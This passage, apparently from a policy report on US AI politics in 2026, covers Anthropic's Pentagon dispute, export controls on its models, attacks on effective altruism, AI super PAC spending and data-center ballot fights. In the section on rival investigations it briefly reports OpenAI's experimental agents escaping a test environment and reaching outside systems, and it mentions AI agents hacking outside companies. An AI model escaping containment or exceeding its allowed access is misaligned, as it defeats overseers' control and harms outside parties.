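On either account, the dispute is only indirect evidence for the backlash thesis. Neither court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its part in passing laws like SB 53. Anthropic's two limits concerned surveillance and weapons, and a civil liberties group could have insisted on them without considering extinction risk. Still, Anthropic said that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and other suppliers had apparently accepted the Pentagon's terms without complaint. Safety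 advocates' ideas may have led to the dispute by shaping Anthropic's behavior, while their influence in legislatures may have contributed little.

Anthropic's supporters in court included some of the safety advocates' usual opponents. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting the company from Chamber of Progress, which had petitioned against SB 1047, and from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which wants a single national AI standard. Dean Ball, who drafted most of the AI Action Plan, joined another brief. Whatever they thought of Anthropic's views on AI, they had good reason to worry about a government that could treat a supplier this way.

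On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November.

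### Officials who kept working with Anthropic

The government did not consistently treat Anthropic as a threat. On April 7 the company announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, to help defenders find weaknesses in important software. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and on April 17 Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together. News reports at the time said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos. MeriTalk reported that the early rulings that spring left Anthropic barred from Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies, and that defense contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers.

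Officials responsible for defending computer networks wanted Mythos, and they seem to have cared less about Amodei's politics than Hegseth did. This weakens the claim that officials believed Anthropic might sabotage its own software. It also suggests that the federal government had no single policy toward the company.

### Early access and export controls

Mythos also worried officials because it could help attackers, as well as defenders, find weaknesses. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government early access to their most capable models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* noted that he signed it without a public ceremony.

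The order directed officials to create a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and to set the level at which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could ask whether their models qualified. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, they could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) listed NIST, the Treasury Department and the National Security Agency among the agencies involved.

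PPC Land described this structure as closely mirroring the Biden rule that Trump had revoked. The comparison is only partly right, because Biden's order made companies report on their models but did not give the government access to the models before release. Trump's order asked for that access, but it required less of companies than Biden's did. It also selected models by their capabilities, which avoids one of the main objections to computing thresholds. However, a company can calculate in advance how many operations it will use in training, but not how a model will score on a classified test.

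Trump's order included a clause denying that it authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" system, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reported. The White House also denied that it was overseeing AI models at all, saying such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

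An earlier draft of the order had asked for 90 days of access, and Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the reduction "a minor win" for David Sacks and the technology industry. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he said companies still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) saw the order as a sign that the government and developers of models with advanced cyber abilities might have to coordinate more closely.

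The fear came true for Anthropic ten days later, on June 12, when the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The models did not return until July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the administration had created a licensing system in practice.

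The June 2 order does not look like retaliation, because it applied to every developer and responded to abilities that also worried European officials. The export controls are harder to judge. The government had spent months attacking Anthropic, and it compelled Anthropic to act but only asked OpenAI. But a government seeking revenge would probably not have let the models return after 19 days, and OpenAI's limited release suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Security seems the likelier main reason, though hostility may have made officials quicker to compel Anthropic instead of asking. The public can't check the government's reasons, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

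The administration took Anthropic's models off the market without any new law from Congress. Whatever the motive, this was stricter control than safety advocates had won anywhere in the United States, since neither SB 53 nor Biden's order let officials block a model. Sacks, who had served in the administration, had earlier accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for supporting SB 53.

The administration was evidently willing to control AI strictly when its own officials could decide how. This is dangerous because companies can't read a secret standard in advance or challenge a decision that departs from it, as they could with a statute. They can do little except stay on good terms with the officials who apply it.

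### September 2026

Public debate about AI catastrophe intensified sharply in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported both statements and a surge in public attention. Coxon's criticism of Anthropic fits badly with the idea that the company was spreading fear to help its business.

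Several of the industry's leaders also called for slower development. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, named Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, and said that their calls followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside companies. Amodei spoke of the need to "pace" AI. A slowdown might protect companies that are already ahead, so the old suspicion of incumbents still had some force. It would also cost them sales, and investors took the threat seriously. Chip stocks plunged after Amodei's remarks, according to Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*

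Trump responded on September 14, the same day he told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax. In social media posts, he compared fear of AI to the investigation of his ties to Russia and to his impeachments. "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", he wrote, adding that only China was happy about it. The following Saturday, he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and announced an "AI Force", but did not make clear what it would be.

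In the same week, the Pentagon posted its slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", over a photo of Trump with a raised fist. The post came from the account of its chief technology officer, Michael, Anthropic's opponent in the contract dispute. Scribner reported that Michael told Fox News the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks, who was no longer AI czar but still advised Trump, repeated his attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he said wanted rules that could handicap the United States against its competitors.

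The timing of the attacks supports the backlash thesis better than anything in the contract dispute. Trump and his officials attacked within days of the industry's most prominent calls for a slowdown, when safety advocates seemed closer than ever to getting one. But Futrelle thought Trump was mainly worried about the stock market, and the timing fits that explanation equally well, because the remarks that made a slowdown more likely also made share prices fall.

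Altman, Hassabis and Musk had asked for much the same thing as Amodei, yet Trump's allies made Amodei the face of "doomerism". Sources told Curi and Caputo that his politics and his focus on safety made him an easy foil. Effective altruism was an easy target for similar reasons. Nolan and Forlini reported that hostile posts used some members' support for open borders against the movement, and that it was easy to caricature as elitist because its members were so young, male and highly educated. They saw the attacks as an attempt to discredit wider concern about AI before it led to legislation.

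### The memo on effective altruism

In the week of September 21, a memo on effective altruism, written by an outside political adviser to Trump, circulated in the White House. According to Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, the adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo also covered abortion, veganism, rights for "digital minds" and Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's disgraced former champion.

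The adviser named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who "built" the effective altruist network, which exaggerates their part in a movement that two Oxford philosophers started. The memo's section on "The Anthropic knot" had a firmer basis because the company had early ties to Open Philanthropy. But the memo did not directly connect the Amodeis to most of its more lurid topics, and caring about shrimp does not make someone wrong about AI.

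Anthropic had been distancing itself from effective altruism for some time. Daniela Amodei said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles that guide Claude, said it was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also denied being a member of the movement. These statements may well be true, but critics are mostly asking about money and personal ties rather than identity. Anthropic would be more convincing if it acknowledged how much its early funders and staff had in common with the movement and explained why that should not matter.

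Effective altruism also had critics outside Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", and that what they said about AI safety was "bullshit". Like many of the investors on the right, this donor had money at stake.

Writers on the left had a different complaint about effective altruism. In *The Nation*, Futrelle dismissed the administration's conspiracy theory but thought the movement had worse faults than its fear of AI. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced it to justify hoarding wealth and power. Trump's allies shared these critics' contempt for the movement but saw it as a left-wing plot against American business rather than a philosophy for billionaires.

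### Rival investigations of money and coordination

Each side also accused the other of running a coordinated campaign. On October 29 the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation by Wang (2026). He alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown by exploiting Coxon's resignation, an incident at OpenAI and an open letter from AI workers.

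Wang traced people and organizations through their past jobs, political donations, funders and accounts on an effective altruism forum. On July 21, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face had disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test environment and gained access to outside systems. A week later, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, had helped organize it.

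Wang found that Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had held an account on the forum since 2015, spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later been a director at Longview Philanthropy. Steven Adler, the other leader he examined, had donated to a political committee funded mostly by Public First, which got most of its money from Anthropic. Wang used Encode's published list of donors to link the group to the movement.

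These links are good evidence that people close to effective altruism helped organize the letter, but weak evidence of a plot, since advocates of every kind use accidents to argue for rules they already wanted. The letter named the two nonprofits, and OpenAI, not an advocacy group, disclosed the incident that prompted it. Nothing Wang found about jobs and donors shows that the organizers planned the campaign before July, or that the signatories didn't mean what they signed.

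Wang's method also finds connections too easily. Suppose that 30% of the jobs, donors and partner groups in AI policy have some link to effective altruism. If a reporter checks six of these for each campaign, all unrelated to one another, the chance of finding at least one link is about 88%, even if the movement had nothing to do with the campaign. To show more than such links, he would have needed a comparison with other campaigns, or messages in which the organizers discussed a plan.

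His argument about Congress was weaker. He pointed out that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced AI bills two days after the disclosure, and that both men had taken donations from Anthropic. But federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such totals normally reflect gifts from employees and company political committees. Obernolte's bill was also an amended version of an existing one, which makes its quick introduction less suspicious.

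Model Republic, an online publication, studied more than 10,000 posts for signs of coordination among the safety advocates' opponents and pointed to a political group, Innovation Council Action. Model Republic had published a similar accusation by Tyler Johnston in January. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) found suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers attacking a bill to keep advanced chips out of China, and he asked whether someone was paying them. Johnston had a stake in these fights because he also ran the small watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025.

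Analyzing posts can show how a message spread, which tracing careers can't. If many accounts use the same odd phrase or repeat the same mistake within a few hours, they probably got it from the same place. A large sample also makes it easier to see when the message began to spread and which accounts spread it. But posts alone can't show who supplied the message or whether anyone paid for it, so an investigator also needs contracts, payment records or a participant willing to talk.

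The campaign against effective altruism is an especially hard case for this method, because the president and the Pentagon were publicly supplying the message. Thousands of people could have repeated "Americanism, not effective altruism" because they saw it and liked it. Similar posts from before mid-September would be stronger evidence, but they could also have had innocent sources. Sacks had been attacking the movement for years, and in May the Breitbart columnist John Nolte called it a "sinister" globalist project.

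Both investigations made a reasonable case that organized groups were involved, but did not show that those groups created the opinions they promoted. Election spending is easier to trace because super PACs must report their donors and spending.

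## Election spending for and against AI regulation, August 2025 to November 2026

The AI industry copied its election strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 crypto's main super PAC network, Fairshake, built up a huge fund, attacked candidates who wanted strict rules and gave money to actual or potential allies in both parties, as Sledge explained in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) put its 2024 spending at $200 million and credited the strategy with results including a major new law on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency.

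Fairshake's most prominent target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. When he lost in 2024, the network announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Brown might have lost anyway, because Ohio voted for Trump by a wide margin that year. But the strategy can work even if the network's claim is false, because a senator who believes it may drop a bill before anyone spends money against him.

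### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, began in August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*, reported that it started with $100 million and would first work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Its two leaders were Josh Vlasto, who was also Fairshake's spokesman, and Zac Moffatt, who ran a Republican consulting firm. The network has a super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

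Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. Other backers included the investor Ron Conway, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but tallies of its federal filings in June 2026 showed only a little over $75 million. The rest may have been pledges, or money in affiliates that don't report to the Federal Election Commission.

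The network's leaders described it as a response to the safety advocates. They said "a vast force" was trying to slow AI and create a patchwork of regulation, and that their group would be "the counterforce". Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, blamed Anthropic's support of state laws and said that without it, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily" (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

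These statements are some of the most direct evidence for the backlash thesis, but the investors' history is evidence against its strong version. Andreessen Horowitz had been one of Fairshake's largest donors, and in December 2023, before California had a bill on frontier models, Horowitz had promised to fund friendly candidates. The firm already had the money, strategy and spokesman, so it would probably have used them on AI eventually. Meta and Google, which had their own disputes with California, also funded super PACs in state races.

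### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

Two former members of Congress, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart, launched Public First in November 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Public First consists of a nonprofit called Public First Action and three super PACs, one supporting Democrats, one supporting Republicans and one supporting both. Carson thought crypto's critics had lost in 2024 partly because nobody had organized money on their side.

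Anthropic has given the nonprofit Public First Action $40 million. It announced the first $20 million in February 2026 and the second in July, and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) confirmed that the second gift was in addition to the first. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by June, before the second gift. Counting that gift, Anthropic had supplied at most about 40% of its money.

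There was also confusion about what the money could pay for. Reuters reported in February that Anthropic would spend it "to back U.S. political candidates", and many other outlets assumed the same. Anthropic (2026) described the first gift as support for "public education about AI" and safeguards, without mentioning a ban on election spending. In April the company said that it had imposed one, but only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. When Anthropic (2026) announced the second gift, it said that both donations were only for public education and policy work and could not pay for attempts to sway an election at any level of government.

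Anthropic should have said so in February. Its silence made Public First look like a much richer opponent than it was, which probably helped the group attract donors and reassure nervous politicians.

The restriction also limits Public First Action's election spending less than it seems to. A nonprofit of this kind may spend on elections if that is not its main activity, which people usually take to mean less than half of its spending. So if Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections. In the second quarter of 2026 it gave almost $10 million to its Democratic super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The nonprofit does not disclose its donors, so the public can't tell whose money that was, although the terms of Anthropic's gift should rule out Anthropic.

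Dario Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman with a computer science degree, had written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. He was running for an open seat in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, which is so Democratic that the June primary would almost certainly decide the election. Many journalists live there, so a defeat would be well publicized.

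*The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a Politico feature, described the ads. The first, in December, said that the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" and cost New York jobs. It also mentioned a fundraiser attended by effective altruists, then showed Sam Bankman-Fried in an orange jumpsuit and asked whether he and Bores should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". Vlasto told Politico that Bores was "part of this 'doomer' ecosystem". Donors connected to AI safety groups had given Bores about $420,000 in the last quarter of 2025. He received another $364,000 from employees of major AI companies.

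Six weeks later the network ran a second ad on a different subject, accusing Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration police. Bores had worked at Palantir until 2019, but he said he had never worked on its ICE contract and had quit in protest over it. The ad did not mention that Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, had co-founded Palantir. Vlasto defended the ad as the kind that works in a Democratic primary.

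The ICE ad suggests that Leading the Future did not expect Manhattan Democrats to reject Bores for regulating AI. Adam Billen of Encode thought the network meant the first ad to show other legislators what would make them a target, and the second to show how unpleasant being targeted would be. If he was right, defeating Bores mattered more to the network than persuading voters to agree with it about AI.

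Public First answered in February with an ad saying that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged $3.5 million to help Bores. He said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI’s threats to make examples of candidates", according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). Jack Schlossberg, one of Bores's rivals, dismissed the contest as "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

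Published totals for AI spending on Bores's race range from $15 million to $27 million. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) gave the lowest figure, more than $15 million, the day before the vote, when the filings were probably incomplete. Sledge's later total of $21.3 million covers only Leading the Future and Public First. Rogelberg's $27 million includes $19 million spent for Bores by all the groups that wanted AI safeguards and $8 million spent against him by Leading the Future.

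The reports give similar figures for the $8 million but differ on Public First's share of the rest, which Politico put at roughly $12 million and Stan at about $15 million. Sledge's total implies about $13 million. On any of these counts, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by about two to one.

### Who won in New York

Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who got 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, also campaigned on AI safety, and supported a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

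Safety advocates saw Bores's loss as a good result for their side. Encode's Nathan Calvin told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". In Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". Before the vote, he had said his side would win either way because Lasher was also "very good on AI issues".

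Kovacevich answered that "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." He had a point, since Public First had spent most of its election money so far on one candidate and could not claim to have elected him. Calvin also left out the $19 million that paid for Bores's rise. The attacks attracted some of that money, but with that much spending, even an unknown assemblyman like Bores would have gained support without them.

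Leading the Future had little reason to celebrate either. Its election-night statement did not name Bores, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Dean Ball, who had drafted most of the AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue that the network should have supported Bores, because Lasher's position on data centers could harm the industry more.

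It is hard to say whether Bores lost because of the attacks. In March each network had a poll showing that its ads were working, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Lasher had other advantages, including $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg and an endorsement from Governor Kathy Hochul. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* emphasized Lasher's long history in Democratic politics and his campaign on housing and affordability. The margin was a few thousand votes, so the ads could have decided the race, but so could Bloomberg's money or Hochul's endorsement. Both leading candidates supported AI regulation, so the voters did not reject it.

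### The November results

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan, who used figures from the writer Molly White's tracker. Crypto groups spent another $170 million. Many headlines combined the two as $250 million, which makes AI spending look much larger than it was.

Most of the AI money went to primaries. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on them, 42% of it for or against Bores. In the general election, Leading the Future spent only about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive races, but that figure includes spending by crypto groups, which put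 more than $64 million into the Ohio Senate race alone.

Among competitive general elections, Leading the Future spent the most in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat whose ads called Graham "Data Center Darline". Stan put the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while White counted nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff.

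Other AI groups also backed losing candidates. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, supported Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost. Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, in his primary, but he lost in November even though his district had been redrawn to favor his party. In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans, one of the two House Republicans who had suggested state laws for the Commerce Department's "onerous" list. Evans lost to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had campaigned for AI regulation.

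In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either side lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but this is less convincing because the Republicans it supported did not do well either.

The spending reports are incomplete. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to the Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules.

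### Why a high win rate says little

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting for theirs. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and Bores was the only one who lost. These records are less impressive than they sound because AI groups mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win.

Fairshake's results show the problem more clearly, because *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) sorts them by how close each race was expected to be. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, for a total of 84 wins in 92 races, or 91%. Fairshake's spokesman claimed 86 wins in 93 races, or about 92%.

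If Fairshake's money had no effect and every competitive race was a coin flip, its candidates would still be expected to win the 74 safe races and nine of the other 18, for a total of 83, or 90%. They actually won 84. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to support losing candidates, because it had put its largest sums into close races. Brown, whose 2024 defeat had made the network feared, won back a Senate seat despite the $64 million spent against him.

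Spending on candidates who are certain to win may help lobbyists get access to grateful committee members, but it can't show that a super PAC can end a politician's career. Leading the Future had copied that threat from Fairshake.

### Data centers and the national swing

Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited anger at data centers with helping to shape key races. On election day, voters in 10 states also decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the industry lost 40 of them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Conneaut, Defiance and other Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Urbana and several more banned them outright, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center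 measures fared across 10 states*. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

People were probably already upset about data centers in the places that put them on the ballot, so the 40 results somewhat overstate the opposition. But in an NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their own community.

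These voters worried about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and few were voting about human extinction from AI. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quoted a Texas organizer who said rural voters resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers". A company could answer most of these complaints by paying for its own power lines and giving up its tax breaks, without testing its models for dangerous abilities. Publishing an excellent safety plan would not, by itself, reduce the water it takes from a town.

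Candidates made the same distinction. James Talarico, who won the Texas Senate race, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for a moratorium on data centers until the legislature could protect water, electricity and property rights. Abbott had ordered a halt to data center permits in September, so by then even a Republican governor with a huge campaign fund apparently saw data centers as a liability.

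Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "AI boosters" by its own scoring. Republicans in general favored data centers much more than Democrats did, so a bad year for Republicans would defeat many boosters whatever voters thought about AI. The finding therefore doesn't establish that voters punished boosters for their position. A better test would compare boosters with other Republicans in similarly close districts.

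Voters had many other reasons to reject Republicans, including Trump, the cost of living and corruption. Rich donors with no particular connection to AI policy also did badly. Gioino's *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (2026) lists the defeats of Elon Musk's preferred candidate in Texas and of the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, who ran for office themselves.

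AI money probably had little influence on the national result. Most of Leading the Future's $10 million went to safe seats, and the total was small compared with the $140 million that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent on ads against data centers. Graham's race is the most likely exception, because taking so much money from the AI industry may have made the "Data Center Darline" ads more believable. But South Carolina was only one of several Senate seats Republicans lost that night, and the AI industry had spent little or nothing on most of the others.

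The New York primary is better evidence about AI money, because a swing between the parties can't explain a contest among Democrats.

### Did the spending deter lawmakers?

The campaign against Bores frightened some legislators at first. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative who works on technology bills, told Politico early in 2026 that watching it was "terrifying". She also said the pressure had brought together about 20 like-minded legislators around the country.

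Leading the Future may have influenced the RAISE Act. The group ran its first ad while Hochul was deciding how far to weaken the bill, and later said it supported the version she signed. But Hochul had her own reasons to copy California's law, and technology companies were lobbying her directly, so the ad was probably not decisive.

After that, there is little sign that the spending deterred legislators. Illinois, one of the first four states that Leading the Future had named, passed the country's strictest frontier AI law almost unanimously. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who had withdrawn his safety bill under White House pressure, attacked AI super PACs in his state Senate campaign and won his June race. Lasher promised much the same agenda as Bores. Nobody can count the bills that legislators were too nervous to introduce, but the legislators most likely to be nervous had seen Bores,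 the network's main target, nearly win and Lasher support the same law.

The campaign did make Bores famous. He said that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", although he had an interest in thinking so. Its effect on voters elsewhere was probably small. Around the time of the primary, AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in a survey by Blue Rose Research, though its importance had grown more than any other issue's. In the NBC exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The pollsters asked about the two together, after months of data center ads, so Bores's primary in Manhattan probably had little effect on the answer.

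There is better evidence that the attacks drew money to groups that favored regulation. Larsen said they were his reason for giving, and Carson and Stewart created Public First explicitly to counter Leading the Future. In June, Public First Action announced it had raised $20 million in ten days. Its organizers credited anger at the attacks on candidates who favored regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Fundraisers often make such claims, and some of those donors would have given anyway. But by late June, groups that wanted AI safeguards had spent nearly $28 million on elections, compared with $22 million from groups that wanted lighter rules.

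Those figures only partly measure the two sides' strength. At the end of June, Public First's three super PACs had about $2 million on hand, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million even after giving $20 million to its two party arms. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million at the end of the election, enough to pay for two more campaigns like the one against Bores.

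## Federal AI bills and the dispute over state law in 2026

The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state AI laws without replacing them, which made it easy to attack. In 2026, supporters of preemption proposed federal rules to replace the state laws. The White House was first, issuing the legislative recommendation that Trump had ordered in December on March 20. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes it as a request for Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and to adopt a minimally burdensome national standard.

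The White House would have let states keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, control zoning for AI infrastructure, and decide how their own police and schools use AI. But it wanted to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

Separating development from use makes some sense, because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, while a landlord or hospital uses it in a particular state. State laws on deepfakes or hiring software mostly regulate use, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the companies that build the models. The new approach would therefore spare many of the laws that the moratorium had threatened, but override the ones the safety advocates cared about most.

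### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. In an op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan wrote that someone would govern AI in any case, and that the remaining question was whether Congress would build a clear national framework.

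The draft would have blocked state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It exempted laws on the use or deployment of AI, laws that apply to everyone, and common law remedies such as negligence suits. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would preempt California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarking AI content. Her office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which also meant preempting them, since the draft made no distinction between the two.

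In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had federal duties much like those in SB 53, with the same deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day.

The audits went further than any state law. Large developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization", or IVO, licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to check whether they were following their frameworks and whether those frameworks were good enough. This addresses the main weakness of the Illinois audits, which check only compliance. But the draft also protected IVOs from lawsuits over losses caused by models they had audited, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. This protection would make it easier to find willing auditors but give them less reason to be careful.

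Much of the rest concerned jobs. Employers planning mass layoffs would have to disclose whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate the share of job losses due to AI. A short section near the end recalls the 2023 controversy over the Horizon fellows. Before an outside fellow did AI-related work for a federal agency, the fellow and the agency head would both have to certify that the fellow would not perform "inherently governmental functions". The summary doesn't mention Horizon or congressional offices, where the fellows had attracted the most criticism.

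### Objections to the draft

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states then signed a bipartisan letter against the draft's preemption provision. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, labor and civil society groups opposed the draft, though it called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

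Safety advocates mostly liked the federal duties but objected to preempting state law. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation and co-founded Public First, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. His group had begun running ads in Trahan's home state before she released the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

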